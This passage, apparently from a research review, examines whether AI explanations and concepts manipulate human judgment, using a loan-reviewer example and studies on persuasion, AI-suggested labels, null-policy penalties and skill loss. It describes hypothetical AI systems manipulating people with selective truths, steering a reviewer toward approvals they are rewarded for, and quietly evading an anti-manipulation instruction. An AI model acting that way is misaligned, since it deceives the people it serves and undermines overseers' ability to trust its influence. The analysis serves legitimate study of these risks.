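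Participants gave false headlines less credence when the explanation did not logically support the verdict. This suggests that people can defend against deceptive explanations by checking whether the conclusion follows. But the loan reviewer could check every step and find nothing wrong. Of the 80 members of the class, 6 defaulted, which is 7.5%, and her rule says to approve when the rate is below 10%.

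The largest study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders, using 18,978 conversations from 6,923 people. In the main experiments, people rated their agreement with a position on British policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with an AI or a human who argued for it, and rated it again. The human persuaders included 56 debaters who had reached at least the semi-finals of major international competitions. The debaters raised agreement by 8.3 points more than a conversation on a neutral subject did, and the AI raised it by 4.6 points more than the debaters did. In a separate experiment, people could give part of a £1 bonus to charity. Compared with a neutral conversation, talking to an AI raised the average gift by about 21 pence, and talking to a professional fundraiser raised it by about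 7 pence.

The AI's advantage seems to have come from how much it said. It averaged 294 words per message, compared with the debaters' 54, and made about 37 factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited its speed and message length to human levels, it made about 12 claims and did no better than debaters who had practised against it. People could hardly tell which persuaders were making things up, and inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones.

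The reviewer, by contrast, changed her mind because she heard one true default rate for one class, and nobody argued with her. Hackenburg and colleagues varied who argued and how much they could say, but let the persuaders describe the issue as they liked. Some persuaders may well have won people over with a new distinction, but the researchers counted claims, so their results don't show how often this happened.

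They also surveyed participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect on those who responded had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable. A concept might last longer, because the reviewer uses hers on every file, while a participant may never think about a 14-minute policy chat again. This is a guess, because the researchers did not follow any concept that participants took from the chats.

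### Experiments on labels and categories

Schroeder, Roy and Kabbara (2025), in *Just Put a Human in the Loop?*, came closer to holding the facts fixed. They hired 410 people to label short quotations from community discussions. Half of the quotations came from New York, where people had discussed Covid-19 and their vaccination decisions, and half came from Boston. For the New York quotations, everyone chose from the same 20 labels, such as "Not wanting to get the virus", and at least five people labelled each quotation. Some participants worked alone, while others also saw labels suggested by a language model.

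Without suggestions, a majority of the annotators chose only 40% of the labels that GPT-4 assigned. When they could see its suggestions, they chose between 81% and 87% of them, depending on how the screen displayed them. The label "Basing decisions on data" went from 4 quotations to 19, which moved it from the rarest personal motive for vaccination to a tie for second most common. An analyst who counted the labels would have drawn a different conclusion about why New Yorkers got vaccinated from the same quotations.

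The annotators who saw suggestions also felt they understood the task better, but they did no better on questions that tested their understanding. This resembles the illusions students had with their assistants. However, the questions were easy because the researchers chose ones on which nearly everyone agreed, so the test could have missed a real improvement.

The simplest explanation for the new labels is that people copied them. Schroeder and colleagues suggest that GPT-4 may instead have had its own version of some of the concepts and passed it on. For the label "Health Education & Support", agreement between GPT-4 and the annotators rose from 0.20 to 0.76, on a scale where 1 is perfect agreement. Annotators who had adopted GPT-4's version of the concept would have kept using it without the suggestions, while those who were only copying would have gone back to their old answers. Each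 person worked under only one condition, so we can't tell from the study which explanation is right.

The same uncertainty affects an experiment in *How human–AI feedback loops alter human perceptual, emotional and social judgements*. Participants decided whether a group of 12 faces was more sad or more happy, then saw a biased AI's answer. They changed their answer 33% of the time when the AI's differed from theirs, and 0.3% of the time when it matched. Someone who believes the AI is good at judging faces could reasonably do this without seeing the faces any differently. In *Unconscious Other's Impression Changer*, biased emotion labels also affected other judgments. When a prototype system rated the emotions of people in videos as more positive or more negative than usual, viewers' impressions of what those people said and did shifted in the same direction.

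In all of these studies, people already had the categories. *The LLM Effect* (Choi, Akter and colleagues, 2024) came closest to having an AI supply them. Four policy experts read interviews about AI policy in India and listed the topics they found. Two of them were given a list of 22 topics that GPT-4 had drawn from the same interviews, and the other two worked without it. Each pair then combined their lists. The pair without GPT-4's list ended up with 27 topics, and the pair with it ended up with 12. The 12-topic pair mostly merged or deleted GPT-4's topics and seldom added their own.

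All four experts then agreed on a final list of 20 topics. Five of these did not appear in GPT-4's list in any form, including policing and surveillance, which the experts insisted on keeping. A set of categories can direct attention in this way. Everyone could read the interviews, but the experts who started from GPT-4's list had less reason to look for topics outside it.

Before the pairs combined their lists, the experts working alone had found 14 and 21 topics, and those with GPT-4's list had found 14 and 12. Much of the difference between the final counts of 27 and 12 arose because the first pair kept everything and the second cut its list down. With only four experts, that could reflect their temperaments rather than GPT-4's list.

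In a second task, the experts assigned the 20 agreed topics to paragraphs of new interviews, once with GPT-4's suggestions and once without. The measure of their agreement with GPT-4 rose from 44% to 72% when they could see its suggestions. Experts can therefore also be influenced in the way that Schroeder and colleagues found among paid online workers. But the topics were familiar to any policy analyst, and no one compared GPT-4's list with a different list drawn from the same interviews. Choi and colleagues therefore can't say whether GPT-4's particular categories changed the experts' judgments or whether any ready-made list would have had the same effect.

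### Whether steering is a fault

Every useful concept changes some judgments, so changing people's judgments is not in itself a fault. For example, a doctor who learns to tell viral from bacterial infections prescribes fewer antibiotics, and nobody considers this a defect in her training.

This objection is right about steering in general. If only 1 of the 20 firms under recoverable strain had defaulted, the concept would have led the reviewer to good borrowers she used to turn away. Stevenson similarly thought that people could use persuasive definitions legitimately. Aberdein (1998), in *Persuasive Definition*, concluded that the term is useful only with a criterion for identifying illegitimate cases, and disagreed with an earlier philosopher about the criterion.

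Keeping her old concepts doesn't protect the reviewer from being steered, either. "Steady income" may cover firms that differ just as much. Her records are consistent with 10 of the 60 steady firms sharing some feature and accounting for all 3 defaults. If so, grouping firms by that feature could have led her to refuse the ones that had it. Dividing the firms as finely as possible wouldn't solve the problem, because a class with one past firm in it has a default rate of either 0% or 100%, and neither is much help in judging the next applicant.

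With only three defaults among 20 firms, the reviewer can't be confident that these firms are over her limit. If such firms really defaulted at a rate of 10%, a group of 20 would still produce three or more defaults about a third of the time. The small sample is a legitimate reason to report on the larger class, but adding the 60 steady firms gives her a more reliable average for all 80 and tells her very little about the 20.

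The problem at the bank was more specific than steering, because the system had the 20 firms' own default rate but grouped the firms in a way that kept the reviewer from seeing it. If a loan breaks even at a 10% default rate, she would refuse the 20 firms as soon as she saw theirs. The doctor's case is different, because learning more about viruses would only give her more reason to withhold the antibiotics.

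The case of the bank that only wants to limit its overall default rate passes the same test, because its reviewer could see the 15% and still approve all 80 loans. The test is harder to apply when nobody has worked out the missing figure, which may be usual for a concept that only the system has. The test also doesn't show why the system combined the two groups. The system may have done so because 20 firms were too few for a reliable estimate, or because the bank had rewarded it for every loan approved. The reviewer approves the same 80 firms in either case, but only the second reason looks like manipulation.

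## Whether explaining can be told apart from manipulating

The loan reviewer gets the same lesson whether the bank's system combined the firms out of statistical caution or to get more loans approved, so nobody can tell from the lesson alone whether the system was teaching or manipulating her. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) describes manipulation as influencing someone to achieve a goal without their full awareness or understanding, and contrasts it with rational persuasion, in which honest arguments lead people to authentically endorse their new beliefs. The reviewer's case fits both descriptions, because everything she heard was true and she endorses her decisions, but she doesn't realise how the averaging affected them.

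### An argument that no useful boundary exists

The AI safety researcher Stuart Armstrong came to doubt that anyone could usefully specify "manipulation" for an AI. His argument has six steps.

1. Almost any AI has a reason to influence people's mental states. It may need people to do something, or its goal may include how they feel, as a friendly AI's goal would.
2. Someone who explains a subject well simplifies it, leaves details out, emphasises what helps and plays down what would confuse.
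3. A clever manipulator does the same.
4. Truthfulness doesn't separate the two, because a speaker can manipulate people with true statements alone. By choosing the order, she can do it even while telling the whole truth.
5. So the only difference seems to be whether people end up with a better understanding of the situation.
6. But an AI that people reward for this outcome is aiming at a particular state of their minds, which is what a manipulator does.

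If the argument is correct, a rule against manipulation would reward an AI for manipulating. Armstrong added that understanding is hard to measure, even before anyone uses the measure as a training target.

It is easy to show that manipulation can be truthful. *Characterizing Manipulation from AI Systems* (Carroll, Chan and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of someone who keeps a traveller off a plane by telling her about real recent crashes. The argument is weaker when it concludes, from what explainers and manipulators share, that understanding is the only difference left. They also differ in why they leave things out. An explainer who drops a figure to keep things short will usually supply it when asked, and would have dropped it just as readily if it had favoured her own view, whereas a manipulator chooses omissions according to which conclusion they help. This difference may be hard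 to detect in an AI, but using it doesn't require anyone to reward the AI for what people end up thinking.

One reader replied that Armstrong had shown only that naive definitions fail. A good one could plausibly exist, the reader said, though it might be too complicated for people to grasp, or the word might cover several conflicting ideas. Another reader asked whether a teacher manipulates her pupils by wanting them to understand something, and noted that teachers seem to measure understanding well enough. Armstrong answered that some groups, most prominently religious ones, regard secular schooling as indoctrination, so people must use their own values to tell teaching from manipulation. This is a weaker claim than his original one, because it rules out a neutral definition but still lets a bank judge its system by the bank's own values.

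It also seems possible to manipulate someone by improving her understanding. Suppose a gambler believes that machine A pays an average of 1 per play and machine B pays 2. The true averages are 1/2 and 2/3, so she overrates both but correctly prefers B. Someone then shows her a long run of genuine results from B. Her estimate for B falls to 2/3, which is right, but her estimate for A stays at 1. She switches to A and earns 1/6 less per play on average, even though her beliefs about the machines are now more accurate. If the other person did this on purpose, it seems fair to call it manipulation.

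The counterexample is also a problem for a proposal meant to avoid Armstrong's last step. Under this proposal, the AI would choose facts by how much they should help the listener's decisions, without aiming for any particular state of mind. But if it calculates this from her existing beliefs, it will never count more results from B as harmful, because she expects any new evidence to leave her choices at least as good as before. Only someone who already knows the true averages can tell that she will switch to the worse machine.

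Armstrong accepted that people could still ban particular practices, since extreme manipulation differs from explanation even if there is no sharp line between them. He also thought that an AI would have less need to manipulate people if its values were closer to theirs. One of his critics preferred to define explanation and permit nothing else, just as a secure computer runs only approved programs. Armstrong thought explanation could be defined, but wasn't confident that anyone could define it in a way that excluded manipulation. The bank could certainly forbid its system to invent default rates, but a ban on combining classes would be much harder to defend, because almost every useful concept combines cases that differ in some way.

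### What the reviewer would have thought otherwise

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, surveyed the definitions AI safety researchers have proposed and found none he could use. He wants to build the distinction into the motives of a future AI, whose other goals could override a vague definition. He fears, for example, that an AI with a rule against manipulation might gradually change people's norms while classing everything it did as helpful advice. A rougher definition is enough for a bank that only wants to judge its own system.

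One proposal compares a person with what she would have been like if the AI had done nothing. Researchers call doing nothing the *null policy*. Byrnes attributes the idea to Max Harms, who offered it in *Formal Faux Corrigibility* (2024) as a stopgap because he had no formal way to distinguish good advice from manipulation. If *V* stands for the person's values, π for the AI's way of acting and π₀ for the null policy, the AI receives a penalty that grows with the difference between

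P(*V* | π) and P(*V* | π₀).

The class "sound or recoverable" led the loan reviewer to approve 20 more firms, all of them strained. If the comparison covered her decisions, it would count this as interference, even if only 1 of the 20 had defaulted and the concept had led her to good borrowers. Byrnes similarly complained that even plain facts change what people want. Harms replied that he meant only *terminal* values, what a person wants for its own sake. Telling him that a shop is closed changes his plans, which is fine, but telling him intense stories about the suffering of pigs might change how much he cares about pigs, which his rule would discourage. Byrnes accepted that he might have overstated the problem.

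With that correction, the comparison no longer flags the helpful concept as manipulation, but it doesn't flag the misleading one either. The reviewer wants to avoid bad loans both before and after the lesson, even if the system chose the class to get more loans approved. She had also never decided what her 10% limit was for. If the new class leads her to decide that the limit is for holding down the bank's overall default rate, it is hard to say whether the system changed her values or helped her find out what they were.

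"Nothing" is also a poor standard if other people are already influencing the reviewer. Suppose a loan broker has been flattering her for months. A system that undid his influence would move her away from what she would have thought without the system. Christiano and colleagues refuse to treat the default situation as trustworthy because other sophisticated agents may have shaped it.

### What she would conclude with unlimited time

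A second standard is based on what a person would eventually conclude on her own, given infinite time and good conditions for thinking. An AI gives advice if it moves her towards that conclusion and manipulates her if it moves her away. Byrnes considers the idea worth exploring, and it handles the loan reviewer's case better than the null policy does. Given the records and enough time, she would work out the strained firms' own default rate, so the combined class counts as manipulation if the bank wanted profit and as advice if the bank only wanted a low overall default rate. The standard also rules out brainwashing, which would be allowed if the AI only had to leave her happy with her new opinion.

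However, the standard ignores the AI's methods. If the reviewer would refuse the strained firms on reflection, a system could lead her to refuse them by inventing a fraud scandal, and this would still count as advice. *The Ethics of Generative AI* (2025) points out that persuasion with good ends, such as healthier behaviour, may still use manipulative means. Adding a rule against lying would exclude the invented scandal, but not a true, misleading story about one strained firm that cheated its lender.

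Reflection may not lead to a definite answer either. Byrnes asks whether a person with infinite time would go mad, and how many people would end up with true beliefs. More thinking would give the reviewer no new data, so she still couldn't tell which future firms will repay. Byrnes also has no idea what training would give an AI such an abstract motive, and he worries that an AI pursuing it might not let people correct it in the meantime.

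### Averaging over the people she might become

In their appendix on subtle manipulation, Christiano and colleagues outline a method that relies on people's later judgment without assuming that all of it is sound. Their wider plan is for an AI to be guided by people's future selves, who will understand more than people do now, but an AI could corrupt those future selves. Honest answers from the AI wouldn't be enough to prevent this, because the methods the researchers study only cover questions that people already understand. People couldn't use such answers to tell random noise from "a clever plan that works for reasons you don't understand".

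They imagine a person who watches a ten-second advertisement that a brilliant marketer designed to promote paperclips. Five years later, she decides that paperclips are wonderful and devotes her time to making them. Nothing in her thinking looks wrong at any point. Before she saw the advertisement, though, she would not have cared which of many advertisements she watched. In almost all the possible futures where she watched a different one, she thinks a world full of paperclips would be pretty bad. An AI that gave weight to all these versions of her would refuse to show her the paperclip advertisement, even if she never learned how it worked or that anyone had tried to manipulate her.

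The method depends on manipulation being rare unless someone selects a person's experiences very carefully. It also keeps the people who judge a possible future separate from the people who live in it, so an AI gains nothing by making the inhabitants easy to please. Christiano and colleagues call the method their best guess and say that making it precise "presents a ton of complications".

The loan system could have divided the 100 firms in several ways, and the previous section's table lists four. The reviewer approves the strained firms only under the division that combines them with the steady firms. Averaging over the four divisions would therefore make her approval look suspicious, which seems right. But this result depends on which divisions the AI counts. If it added a dozen more that mix strained firms with steady ones, which would be easy, her refusals would look odd instead.

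An excellent concept can look suspicious too. Suppose that only 1 of the 20 strained firms had defaulted, and that only trading history separated them from the rest. If the system divided the 40 firms with falling income by region, trade or size, each group would have a default rate of about 20%, and she would refuse them all. She would lend to the 20 good borrowers only if she learned the right concept, so the average would count against that concept. Christiano and colleagues describe the same problem using air. If most possible atmospheres would slowly drive people mad, averaging over atmospheres makes sanity look like the anomaly. They would let other arguments outweigh the average, for example that people are adapted to the ordinary atmosphere. A concept that nobody has used before has no such argument in its favor.

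This is a serious difficulty for anyone who learns concepts from AI. A system that searches thousands of groupings for the most useful one selects as carefully as the paperclip marketer does, so a learner can't tell what a system was selecting for from how carefully it selected.

### An AI that doesn't mind what she decides

The remaining proposal is to judge an AI by what it aims for. The AI should give people relevant information but have no preference about what they end up wanting. This test classifies the bank's two explanations correctly. A system that combined the firms because 20 were too few isn't aiming for any particular number of loan approvals, while a system that the bank rewards for every loan is aiming for more of them. Applying the test doesn't require deciding how many loans the reviewer ought to approve.

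Byrnes agrees that it fits people's intuitions well. He thinks people ordinarily judge manipulation by asking whose free will an action came from. If Bob lies to someone about what a button does and she presses it, people trace the press to Bob's will rather than hers. He considers this way of thinking incoherent, because every decision has causes outside the person who makes it, and he thinks an AI that predicted people well enough would have little use for it. One commenter replied that manipulation can be described without free will. In the commenter's description, one party tells another something false or incomplete, which predictably gives her a false belief, and she acts on that belief in a way that serves the first party's preferences.

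Byrnes objects to indifference mainly because he doubts that an AI could discover unfamiliar truths and explain them to people without caring whether they understood. He thinks this will be the most important use of advanced AI. He wants the AI to resemble a "disagreeable nerd" who notices where people are confused and keeps looking for a better explanation. Such an AI is trying to put people's minds in a particular state. Nominally, it is trying to change only their beliefs, but beliefs and desires affect each other.

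The loan system is in this position whenever it teaches well. If the reviewer puts the bakery in the wrong class, the system has to detect the mistake and try another example. A system that ignored the result would recite the definition and stop, which is how she acquired an illusion of understanding in the first place. But a system that keeps trying until she grasps the concept will also change which loans she approves, and it may be able to predict how. Carroll and colleagues similarly point out that a system that chooses the order of maths exercises is meant to change what students believe and would be useless if it didn't.

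The best reply is that an AI can aim for people to understand the evidence and arguments without aiming for them to reach a particular conclusion. The loan system would keep teaching until the reviewer could explain where the 7.5% and the 15% came from, and what each meant for the bank's profits. If she still approved all 80 firms, it would not try to change her mind. This answers Byrnes's objection as it applies to teaching, because trying to get someone to follow an argument is different from trying to get her to accept it. But it leaves open which evidence the AI should explain, and the system has far more groupings than the reviewer has time to learn. An AI could select the ones that favour lending, teach them well and still leave the decision to her. So the AI must also choose what to teach without favouring a conclusion.

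Other replies proposed restricting how an AI influences people. One commenter suggested that it should shape people's beliefs only on questions they had asked, and should do so without considering how they might act as a result. If it was concerned about the consequences, it would have to say so openly, with arguments a person could follow, rather than let the concern shape how it framed the subject. The loan system could then write "I combined these groups because one of them was small", and the reviewer would know to ask for the small group's figures.

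Another commenter proposed judging a change of mind by whether the person would trust it in advance. People expect to know more tomorrow and would usually defer to their later opinions, but not to opinions they might form while drunk. Many people similarly refuse heroin, although they expect they would want more of it after trying it. The reviewer could ask whether she would trust her judgment after someone had shown her only the average and not the parts. She probably wouldn't, but she could ask this only if she knew the parts had been left out.

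People could also instruct an AI to avoid anything they would consider manipulative and to report doubtful cases. A sceptic in the same discussion imagined giving this instruction to an AI with a slight fondness for pink ponies. The AI would look for ways to promote ponies that its user wouldn't think to object to, and might steer her away from asking about them. The proposal's defender answered that an AI that truly wanted to follow the instruction wouldn't look for ways around it. They disagreed about whether training can produce that motive, and defining manipulation can't settle that question.

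### A system that means well

Suppose the bank's system has no objective that depends on the number of loans. It compared many ways of grouping the firms, rated "sound or recoverable" the best because its default rate was estimated from 80 firms rather than 20, and taught it to the reviewer. Philosophers' accounts of manipulation differ on whether this system manipulates the reviewer.

Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum (2018), in *Online Manipulation*, define manipulation as hidden influence, the covert subversion of another person's power to make decisions. In *Technology, autonomy, and manipulation* (2019), they add that it works by targeting and exploiting weaknesses in how that person decides. The reviewer has such a weakness, because she applies her limit to whatever class she is given without noticing the effect. But the system didn't target that weakness, so on this account it influenced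 her without manipulating her.

The account has trouble with manipulation that people can see. Franklin, Tomei and Gorman (2023), in *Strengthening the EU AI Act*, mention guilt trips, which can work even when the victim knows what is happening. They treat covertness as a good but fallible sign of manipulation. Influence can also go unnoticed without being manipulative, since pupils seldom notice how a new concept redirects their attention, even when the teacher is blameless. Susser and colleagues consider lost autonomy the deeper harm of manipulation, but Klenk and Hancock (2019), in *Autonomy and online manipulation*, replied that only empirical testing could show that manipulative technology causes such a loss. Nobody has tested whether a reviewer in this position becomes less able to run her own affairs.

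Michael Klenk has also defended a different definition, on which carelessness is what makes influence manipulative. A manipulator wants someone to think or do something but doesn't choose her methods for how well they reveal good reasons to that person. This definition makes the well-meaning system harder to excuse. The system had the 15% figure, an excellent reason to refuse 20 of the loans if the bank wanted profit. If it compared groupings only by how reliable their averages were, and never considered what the reviewer needed to see, it was careless even though it was sincere. If it considered showing her both figures and decided that 3 defaults among 20 firms would mislead her more than they helped, it wasn't careless, though she might dispute its judgment.

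Carroll and colleagues identified four criteria that definitions of manipulation use: incentive, intent, covertness and harm. The table applies these criteria to the well-meaning system and to one that the bank rewards for every loan. The comparison assumes that training rewarded the well-meaning system for the reviewer's understanding.

| Criterion | Well-meaning system | System rewarded for loans |
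|---|---|---|
| Incentive: can it earn more reward by changing her mind? | Yes, by making her understand | Yes, by making her approve |
| Intent: does it plan for that effect? | Yes for her understanding, no for her approvals | Yes for her approvals, if it plans at all |
| Covertness: is she unaware of how it changes her judgment? | Yes, unless it mentions the averaging | Yes, unless it mentions the averaging |
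| Harm: is the bank worse off than without the lesson? | Yes if it wants profit, which falls from 30 to 20 | Yes if it wants profit, which falls from 30 to 20 |

The two systems give the same lesson, so they don't differ in covertness or harm. Their incentives differ only if we consider which change of mind earns the reward. Carroll and colleagues also note that an incentive isn't enough for manipulation, since a system may never learn to act on it. Telling the two systems apart therefore depends mostly on intent.

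Carroll and colleagues say that a system intends an effect if people can understand the system as reasoning or planning about how its behaviour serves some objective. They also describe Hal Ashton's stricter test, based on criminal law, which requires that the system had alternatives, could observe the result, foresaw that its action would cause it, and benefited from it. Both loan systems could have taught the three-way division instead, can see which loans the reviewer approves, and may foresee that she will approve 20 more. Only the system that the bank rewards for loans benefits from the extra approvals, so by this test a well-meaning system may knowingly cause them without intending them.

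Researchers don't agree on how to measure intent. Ashton's test requires them to know what a system foresees and what benefits it, which they can't easily read from a language model. Carroll and colleagues add that an AI may use different concepts from people, so an observer who examined its inner workings might not recognize a plan to influence someone. This is a particular problem when the AI is teaching those unfamiliar concepts.

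*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) defines manipulation as deliberately subverting honesty, transparency and human autonomy. The well-meaning system isn't manipulating anyone by that definition, but the concept it teaches may still be bad. A commenter on Byrnes's survey observed that his disagreeable nerd is hard to tell from a sincere conspiracy theorist, who also wants people to understand and keeps finding new ways to explain. The nerd can't tell which he is by examining his own motives, because the conspiracy theorist's are just as good. If the bank's records come from years of cheap credit, a system could care about the reviewer's reasons, hide nothing from her and still teach her to lend to firms that will fail.

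The law may not need to settle what an AI intends. *Manipulation and the AI Act* (2025) suggests that the relevant intention could instead be that of the system's designers or user, or that foreseeable harm could be enough, as it is in negligence. Whoever built the loan system could have foreseen that the combined class would hide the strained firms' default rate, and could have programmed the system to show that rate.

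## Testing whether a person has grasped a concept

A bank can find out whether its reviewer grasps "recoverable strain" without knowing what the system or its builders intended. It has to test what she can do with the concept without the system's help, and compare that with what she could have done without the lesson. A small group of machine-learning researchers has made this kind of comparison since 2018, using an idea from the 1980s.

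### Michie's standard

In 1988 the British computer scientist Donald Michie proposed three standards for machine learning, which Muggleton, Schmid and colleagues (2018) set out in *Ultra-Strong Machine Learning*. A system meets the weak standard if its predictions improve as it gets more data. It meets the strong standard if it also expresses what it has learned in symbols that people can read. It meets the ultra-strong standard if it teaches a person what it has learned well enough that she does better than she would have by studying the same data alone.

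Muggleton and colleagues defined how comprehensible a rule is by how accurately people classify new cases after studying it briefly and then losing sight of it. Ai, Muggleton and colleagues (2020), in *Beneficial and Harmful Explanatory Machine Learning*, turned this into a measure of teaching:

explanatory effect = average score after studying the machine's explanation − average score after studying the examples alone

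Suppose one group of reviewers learns "recoverable strain" from the system's explanation and sorts 80% of new firms correctly, while another group sees only the labelled firms and sorts 70% correctly. The explanatory effect is 10 percentage points. A negative effect means the explanation did harm. Nobody can calculate the effect for the four grandmasters because they had no comparison group.

Muggleton and colleagues tested a system that states its results as logical rules. They disguised the concept "grandparent" as a relation in an imaginary branch of chemistry so that participants would not recognise it. Participants could not work out the concept from examples, but they could apply the system's rule correctly. This was the first demonstration of Michie's ultra-strong standard. However, the participants already knew what a grandparent was, so the system may only have helped them apply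 a familiar idea in an unfamiliar setting.

The 2020 study used noughts and crosses, disguised as a contest for territory on three islands. Players tried to choose the best move in 15 positions, trained on others and then faced 15 more, rotated and reflected versions of the first set. Some players also saw explanations of a strategy that a machine had learned. Simple explanations that saved players mental work improved their scores. But when the strategy was too complex, players who had seen a correct explanation of it did significantly worse than those who had taught themselves.

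### Explanations written by language models

The explanations in these early experiments came from templates that experts had written by hand. In *Ultra Strong Machine Learning*, Ai, Langer and colleagues (2025) tried to replace the experts with language models. They wanted to teach people to find a fault efficiently by choosing the test that comes closest to dividing the possible causes in half. If one of eight gates in a circuit is faulty, a test that separates four gates from the other four yields one bit of information. A test that checks a single gate yields about 0.54 bits on average, because it usually rules out only that gate.

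The researchers analysed results from 144 people, who all practised on electrical circuits and got feedback on their answers. Forty had no explanation, 62 read explanations by language models, and 42 read short explanations by experts. Everyone then chose the first test to perform in 15 new problems. Five were about circuits, five about blocked water pipes, and five about finding a number in an ordered list. The last two kinds showed whether people could use the strategy outside circuits.

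The groups did not differ significantly on circuits (p = 0.32), pipes (p = 0.85) or lists (p = 0.41). The explanations may still have helped, since groups of this size would often miss an effect smaller than about half a standard deviation. Among the 56 people who had done best on their first problem, those with the experts' explanations scored about one standard deviation higher on circuits than either of the other groups. The researchers found this while exploring subgroups, so it needs to be confirmed in a new trial.

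The researchers had also asked language models to rate the explanations. The models rated the machine-written ones higher than the handwritten templates, even though those templates had taught people successfully in earlier experiments. In the new trial, the experts' explanations were brief and stuck to the main rule, while the machine-written ones were longer and more elaborate. Models newer than those of early 2025 may write better lessons, but a high rating from another model is poor evidence that they do.

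### Questions that people can get wrong

A high test score is weak evidence that a person has grasped a concept if people who misunderstand it could score as well. *Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models*, by Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues (2025), formalizes this point. They represent an interpretation of a concept as a function *f* that returns 1 for uses it counts as valid and 0 for all others. The correct interpretation is *f*\*. The set *F*ₕ contains all the interpretations that people might hold, including mistaken ones. A *keystone set* is a minimal set of questions that a person can answer all correctly only if her interpretation is *f*\*.

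Suppose a firm has a "long trading history" if the same owners have run it for a long time, whatever it sells. A learner might instead count from the year the firm opened, count only the years in its present trade, or require both the same owners and the same trade. The table gives the answer to "Does this firm have a long trading history?" under each interpretation.

| Interpretation | 40-year-old bakery, nothing changed | 40-year-old bakery, sold last year | 40-year-old family bakery, turned caterer last year |
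|---|---|---|---|
| Same owners (correct) | Yes | No | Yes |
| Years since it opened | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Same trade | Yes | Yes | No |
| Same owners and same trade | Yes | No | No |

The bank learns nothing from answers about the first bakery, and everyone would get a perfect score on a hundred firms like it. The other two form a keystone set, because only the correct interpretation gives "no" for the one that was sold and "yes" for the one that became a caterer. The bakery that first puzzled the loan reviewer had changed both its owners and its trade, so asking about it would reveal the mistake only in people who count from the year a firm opened.

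To write such questions, a tester has to know what mistakes people are likely to make. Maths teachers know the usual mistakes with fractions from marking so many of them, but nobody has that experience with a concept an AI system introduced last month. The bank could start by asking a few learners how they would treat some unusual cases and why, then write questions that anyone making the same mistakes would get wrong.

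Mancoridis and colleagues developed the framework to show that exams designed for people may not work for language models, which can misunderstand concepts in ways no person would. They tested seven models, including GPT-4o, on 32 concepts from literature, game theory and psychology. The models defined the concepts correctly 94.2% of the time. After giving a correct definition, they failed 40% of the time when asked to produce an example, and misclassified just over a quarter of the examples they were shown. These models are now old, and the figures may not hold for current ones.

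The researchers call this *potemkin understanding*, after the legend of fake villages that looked real from the front. They point out that we normally trust someone who can define a haiku to know what a haiku is. That trust is reasonable if the person worked out the definition herself, but not if an AI system showed it to her a minute ago. Asking for a definition is therefore a worse test of the loan reviewer than of someone who learned by sorting firms.

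### Taking the AI away

The simplest way to expose deference is to take away whatever the learner has been deferring to. According to *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), controlled studies repeatedly find that people do better with AI help but are no better, or worse, when they work without it afterwards. The results vary a lot depending on how the assistant works.

In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation*, a trial for the AI company Anthropic, Shen and Tamkin (2026) came close to testing whether people had learned new concepts. They gave 52 software developers up to 35 minutes to complete two tasks with Trio, a library for writing programs that do several things at once. None had used it before. Half could consult a GPT-4o assistant that could write the whole solution. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

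Those who had used the assistant scored 4.15 points lower out of 27 (p = 0.010) and had not finished the tasks significantly faster. The paper reports a 17% difference, although 4.15 out of 27 is closer to 15%. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, a skill that overseers especially need, probably because the developers without AI had run into more errors and had to fix them. The developers without AI also felt they had learned more, so those with AI may have had some idea of what they had missed.

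How people used the assistant seemed to matter. Four developers who had it write all their code averaged 39% on the quiz, while seven who asked it only about concepts averaged 65%. But these groups are tiny, and the developers chose their own methods, so those who asked about concepts might have learned more anyway.

Keeping AI out of an unaided test is hard. In Shen and Tamkin's first pilot study, 35% of the people who were supposed to work without AI used it. Stricter warnings in the second pilot only reduced this to about 25%. The researchers switched to another recruitment platform and checked screen recordings. They then noticed that people were finding answers to some questions in the wording of others, so they split the quiz into separate pages.

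The largest of these withdrawal studies, Liu, Christian and colleagues' *AI Assistance Reduces Persistence and Hurts Independent Performance* (2026), recruited 1,222 people for three experiments. Two used fraction problems and the third used reading questions. Some people had an assistant based on GPT-5 that already had the answers. They lost access to it without warning before the last three problems, which were the same for everyone.

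| Experiment | People analysed | Solved: after using AI / never had AI | Skipped: after using AI / never had AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fractions, first | 305 | 57% / 74% | 20% / 11% |
| Fractions, second | 585 | 71% / 77% | 10% / 7% |
| Reading | 168 | 76% / 89% | 8% / 1% |

The first experiment probably exaggerates the effect. Liu and colleagues excluded people who solved fewer than three of the first 12 problems, but the AI could help weak students solve that many. In the second experiment, they based exclusions on an unaided test at the start. The gap shrank from 17 points to 6, and the difference in skipping was no longer significant.

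Skipped problems also make the scores harder to interpret. In the second experiment, people who had used AI solved about 79% of the problems they attempted, compared with 83% for the others. Part of the gap in the table therefore comes from people giving up, and someone who gives up may still understand the problem. Participants' pay did not depend on their answers, so they had little reason to persist. Most had also learned fractions at school. The experiments show how a few minutes of help affected their effort and practice, but not whether they could have learned a new concept from the AI.

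An AI system can also affect an unaided test through the work it leaves behind. In *(Im)Paired Programming*, Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) had 54 students build a simple web game. Some used an agent that wrote code for them, and others used a chatbot that gave only general snippets. The students with the agent produced better games but did much worse on questions about their own code. When all the students had to add features without the agent, those who had used it earlier did slightly better, apparently because they started from better code. This advantage reversed once the researchers accounted for the quality of the first version. So a bank should test its reviewer on files that contain none of the system's notes.

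Ordinary work records can't replace an unaided test, because they show only what the person and the system achieved together. Yao (2026), in *When the Scaffold Stays On*, followed 10,419 users of Codeforces, a programming site that doesn't enforce any limit on AI use. Two programmers there could submit equally good work even if only one had learned the skill. Yao compared the site's records with entry to supervised contests that prohibit AI. The patterns were consistent with the contests admitting people who had used AI to support their practice and excluding people who had used it as a substitute for practice.

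### Accepting the system's mistakes

A person could pass an unaided test and still accept a wrong label when the system shows her one. The bank can test for this by deliberately attaching wrong labels to some files and presenting those labels as the system's own, but it must not judge her by ordinary accuracy.

Suppose the system labels 2,000 firms and gets 95% of them right. A reviewer who defers to it accepts 95% of the right labels and 95% of the wrong ones. A reviewer who grasps the concept accepts 90% of the right labels and 20% of the wrong ones.

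| | Reviewer who defers | Reviewer with grasp |
|---|---|---|
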